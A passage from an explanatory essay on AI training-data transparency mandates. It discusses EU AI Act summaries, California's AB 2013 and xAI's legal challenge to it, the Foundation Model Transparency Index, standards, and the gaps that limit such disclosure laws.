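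The search took place more than six months before the AI Office could impose fines, so it doesn't show how developers have behaved since then. Maynard has been collecting the summaries that developers have filed, and concludes in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that they reveal more about the state of the regulation than about the models.

The summaries were hard to find because the Act requires only that developers publish them alongside the model. One was an interactive web page that was hard to save, and another was a file on Google Drive. The researchers recommend that the AI Office host all the summaries on a single website.

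### California's AB 2013

California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, counts twelve categories of information that developers have to summarise on their websites. They include

- where the data came from and what purpose it serves,
- roughly how many data points there are,
- when and how the developer collected the data, and whether it bought or licensed any,
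- whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent,
- whether it includes personal information or aggregate information about consumers,
- how the developer cleaned or changed the data, and
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

The bill became vaguer as it passed through the legislature. Shen and colleagues report that the first version required "a description" of the data, which became "a high-level summary" after companies raised concerns about trade secrets and feasibility. Later changes allowed developers to give the number of data points as a general range. Lawmakers also narrowed the bill from AI in general to generative AI. The California Labor Federation had supported it partly because employers might use AI in hiring, but a model that only recommends or rejects applicants may now fall outside the law.

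The law names no agency to enforce it. California's attorney general could probably sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A private party would have to show that it lost money because of the developer's failure to disclose, and could obtain only a court order or its money back. An author who objected to a company's use of her book would do better to sue for copyright infringement.

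Evidence on compliance is limited to examples. Shen and colleagues examined statements from three large developers soon after the law took effect. OpenAI's was short and general. Google published a similarly brief statement for all of its generative AI services, acknowledging that datasets "may include" copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic's was the most detailed and tried to address every requirement. None was specific enough for a person to tell whether the developer had used their data.

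xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued to block the law. It argued that the state was taking its trade secrets, in violation of the Fifth Amendment, and forcing it to speak, in violation of the First. It also argued that the law did not make clear how the information would help consumers, so the real beneficiaries would be its competitors. A federal court in California ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company appealed.

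The appeal is before the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. According to LawAI, a legal research organisation, the parties disagree about how strictly courts should examine a law that compels a company to publish facts about its product. The answer could affect other AI transparency laws, including any that require companies to publish the results of outside audits.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

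Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index covers what developers disclose, whether or not a law requires it. Its researchers list specific facts that a developer could make public, called indicators, and assess which ones each company has disclosed. In the first edition, from 2023, ten indicators concerned data, including its size and make-up, how the developer selected and processed it, and whether it contained copyrighted or personal material.

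Orr reports that the December 2025 edition, published two years later, still found the composition of training data among the things developers disclosed least, particularly how they had acquired the data and its characteristics.

The index makes companies comparable, which California's law does not do because it prescribes no format. But the index measures only whether a developer has disclosed a fact, and an evaluator also needs to know whether the fact is correct. Shen and colleagues add that the goal of each indicator, such as protecting privacy or copyright, is unclear.

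### Technical standards

Standards could give auditors a way to check whether a dataset is "sufficiently representative". Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a company complies if it follows a harmonised standard, which is one that European standards bodies wrote at the Commission's request and the EU has listed in its Official Journal. A harmonised standard on data might specify how to compare a dataset with the people a system will judge, and what to record about the comparison.

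JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies, is responsible for the AI standards. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, published shortly before the new start dates became law, reports that work on the standards was continuing despite the delay. Until they are finished, the hiring company has to interpret Article 10 for itself, and its auditor may interpret it differently.

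The voluntary ISO/IEC 5259 series of international standards covers how to measure and manage the quality of data for machine learning. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance on AI risks, including bias. Neither requires developers to publish anything. Following an international standard also does not create a presumption of compliance with EU law unless the EU adopts it as a harmonised standard.

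Even a good standard would probably specify a method for deciding how much data is enough, rather than a universal amount. The number of records needed for each group varies greatly between tasks, and a percentage threshold can fail in the same way as New York City's 2% rule for small groups.

### Three gaps in disclosure rules

Shen and colleagues argue that laws on data transparency fail for three reasons, which they call gaps in specification, enforcement and impact.

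The specification gap is the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and what it makes developers disclose. One aim is to protect personal data, but no current law lets people ask whether a particular record was in the training data. Public summaries also leave out the samples an auditor would need to judge whether the data is representative.

This part of the argument is convincing because it depends only on what can be learned from each kind of disclosure. It applies less to Article 10, under which national authorities can inspect the data itself. But those authorities may not have the staff to do so, and an independent evaluator still sees only what the company chooses to share.

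Shen and colleagues use food labels to illustrate the enforcement gap. Supporters of AI transparency often compare it to the nutrition labels that became widespread in the United States after 1973. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their content of vitamins A and C. The agencies responsible for food labels later stopped checking them by random sampling. From 1998 to 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Consumers cannot sue under federal law, but competitors can, and the juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola for advertising a drink as pomegranate juice.

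AI developers' claims about their training data are harder to check than a juice maker's claims about vitamins. The FDA could buy a carton of juice and measure the vitamins without the manufacturer's help, but nobody, including a competitor, can measure a model's training data by buying access to the model. Tests for whether a particular document was in the training data work poorly. Shen and colleagues also doubt that government agencies have enough AI experts to investigate complaints.

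They published in January 2026, before the EU's enforcement powers took effect, but already considered the EU's system much stronger than California's. The AI Office has authority, a template and the power to fine, but it has not yet shown that it can find a false statement in a summary that looks complete.

The impact gap arises when a developer discloses accurate information and nothing changes. Few customers would read a long account of data processing, just as few read privacy policies. Those who did might have no real alternative, because most large language models are trained on much the same web pages. Companies can also satisfy the wording of a law in unhelpful ways. After the United States began requiring labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be punished for declaring it than for leaving it out. Google's statement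 that its datasets "may include" copyrighted and personal data is similarly unhelpful, since it is hard to prove wrong and gives copyright holders almost nothing to act on.

Shen and colleagues conclude that each law should have a clear purpose, a standard format and an agency with the resources to enforce it. They also want disclosures to serve journalists, researchers and non-profits who can interpret them for everyone else. Outside evaluators could interpret disclosures better than most, since they can test a model for the faults that its data makes likely.

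### Orr's objection to lists of contents

Orr argues that even a much more detailed list would leave out what matters most, which is how and why developers chose the data. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own web crawlers, but outsiders don't know how these find and prioritise new pages. Earlier research found that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. Orr adds that developers usually write documentation afterwards, as a tidy story that hides how much they improvised and which decisions someone might have contested.

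Knowing a crawler's rules would help an evaluator work out whose writing is missing from the data, which a list of websites does not show.

Developers' reasons for their data choices are less useful for judging a model than the contents of the data. If the hiring company left out applications from small employers, the model may do badly on applicants to small employers whether the company did this to save money or by accident. Reasons are also harder to verify, because an auditor can check a list of sources against the data, but a company can write a plausible explanation for almost any choice. Reasons matter more for deciding whether the company was careless and who should pay for the harm.

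### The case for disclosure and developers' objections

Supporters of these laws see them as ordinary consumer protection. Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On*, by people who filed a brief in the xAI case, compares training data to the ingredients of breakfast cereal and argues that the public has a right to make informed decisions about new technology. California lawmakers similarly argued that people cannot choose sensibly between AI products if they know nothing about the data behind them.

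Secrecy also hinders research. Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* says that journalists and scholars who want to study the data behind commercial models have to examine public datasets instead. The *Washington Post*, for example, analysed a public collection called C4 because it could not see ChatGPT's training data. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* says that developers used to reveal more, but became secretive to gain a competitive advantage and avoid liability.

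Even a vague summary has some value for an evaluator, because it commits the developer to a public statement that a whistleblower, a leaked document or a lawsuit might later contradict. If a company states that it used no customer data and an auditor finds some, the auditor has evidence of a false claim as well as a problem with the data. A developer who says only that the data "may include" something has made no claim that such evidence could contradict.

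Developers' main objection is that disclosure reveals trade secrets. In its complaint, xAI describes AB 2013 as handing competitors "a roadmap" to how it trains its models. This is plausible for some facts, such as the exact proportions of each source or a filtering method that took years to develop, but much less plausible for whether a dataset contains personal information. The objection also applies only to publishing the facts, not to showing them to an auditor who has agreed to keep them confidential. Neither California's law nor the EU's summary requirement lets developers choose a confidential audit instead of publication.

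Legal exposure may be the stronger motive for staying silent. A developer that names its sources makes it easier for copyright holders to sue, and Shen and colleagues note that it could be rational to break a disclosure law instead. At $2,500 per violation, a developer would have to commit 600,000 violations to owe the $1.5 billion that Anthropic paid to settle the lawsuit over pirated books. Fines under the AI Act can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion. Developers therefore have much less incentive to stay silent in Europe, if they expect the AI Office to impose large fines.

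The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argues in *AI Model Facts* that when a law punishes mistakes in disclosures, companies have to spend a lot to avoid making any. Google can afford the lawyers, but a start-up may have to take the money from product development. The firm invests in start-ups, so it has an interest in lighter rules.

The EU partly allows for this by letting smaller companies use a simplified form for the technical documentation of high-risk systems. But the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) reports that the four developers that had published a public summary by then had all done so for small or open-source models, so early experience does not support the idea that only large companies can manage one. Openness probably made the task easier, since a developer that already publishes its datasets has little left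 to hide and good records to copy from.
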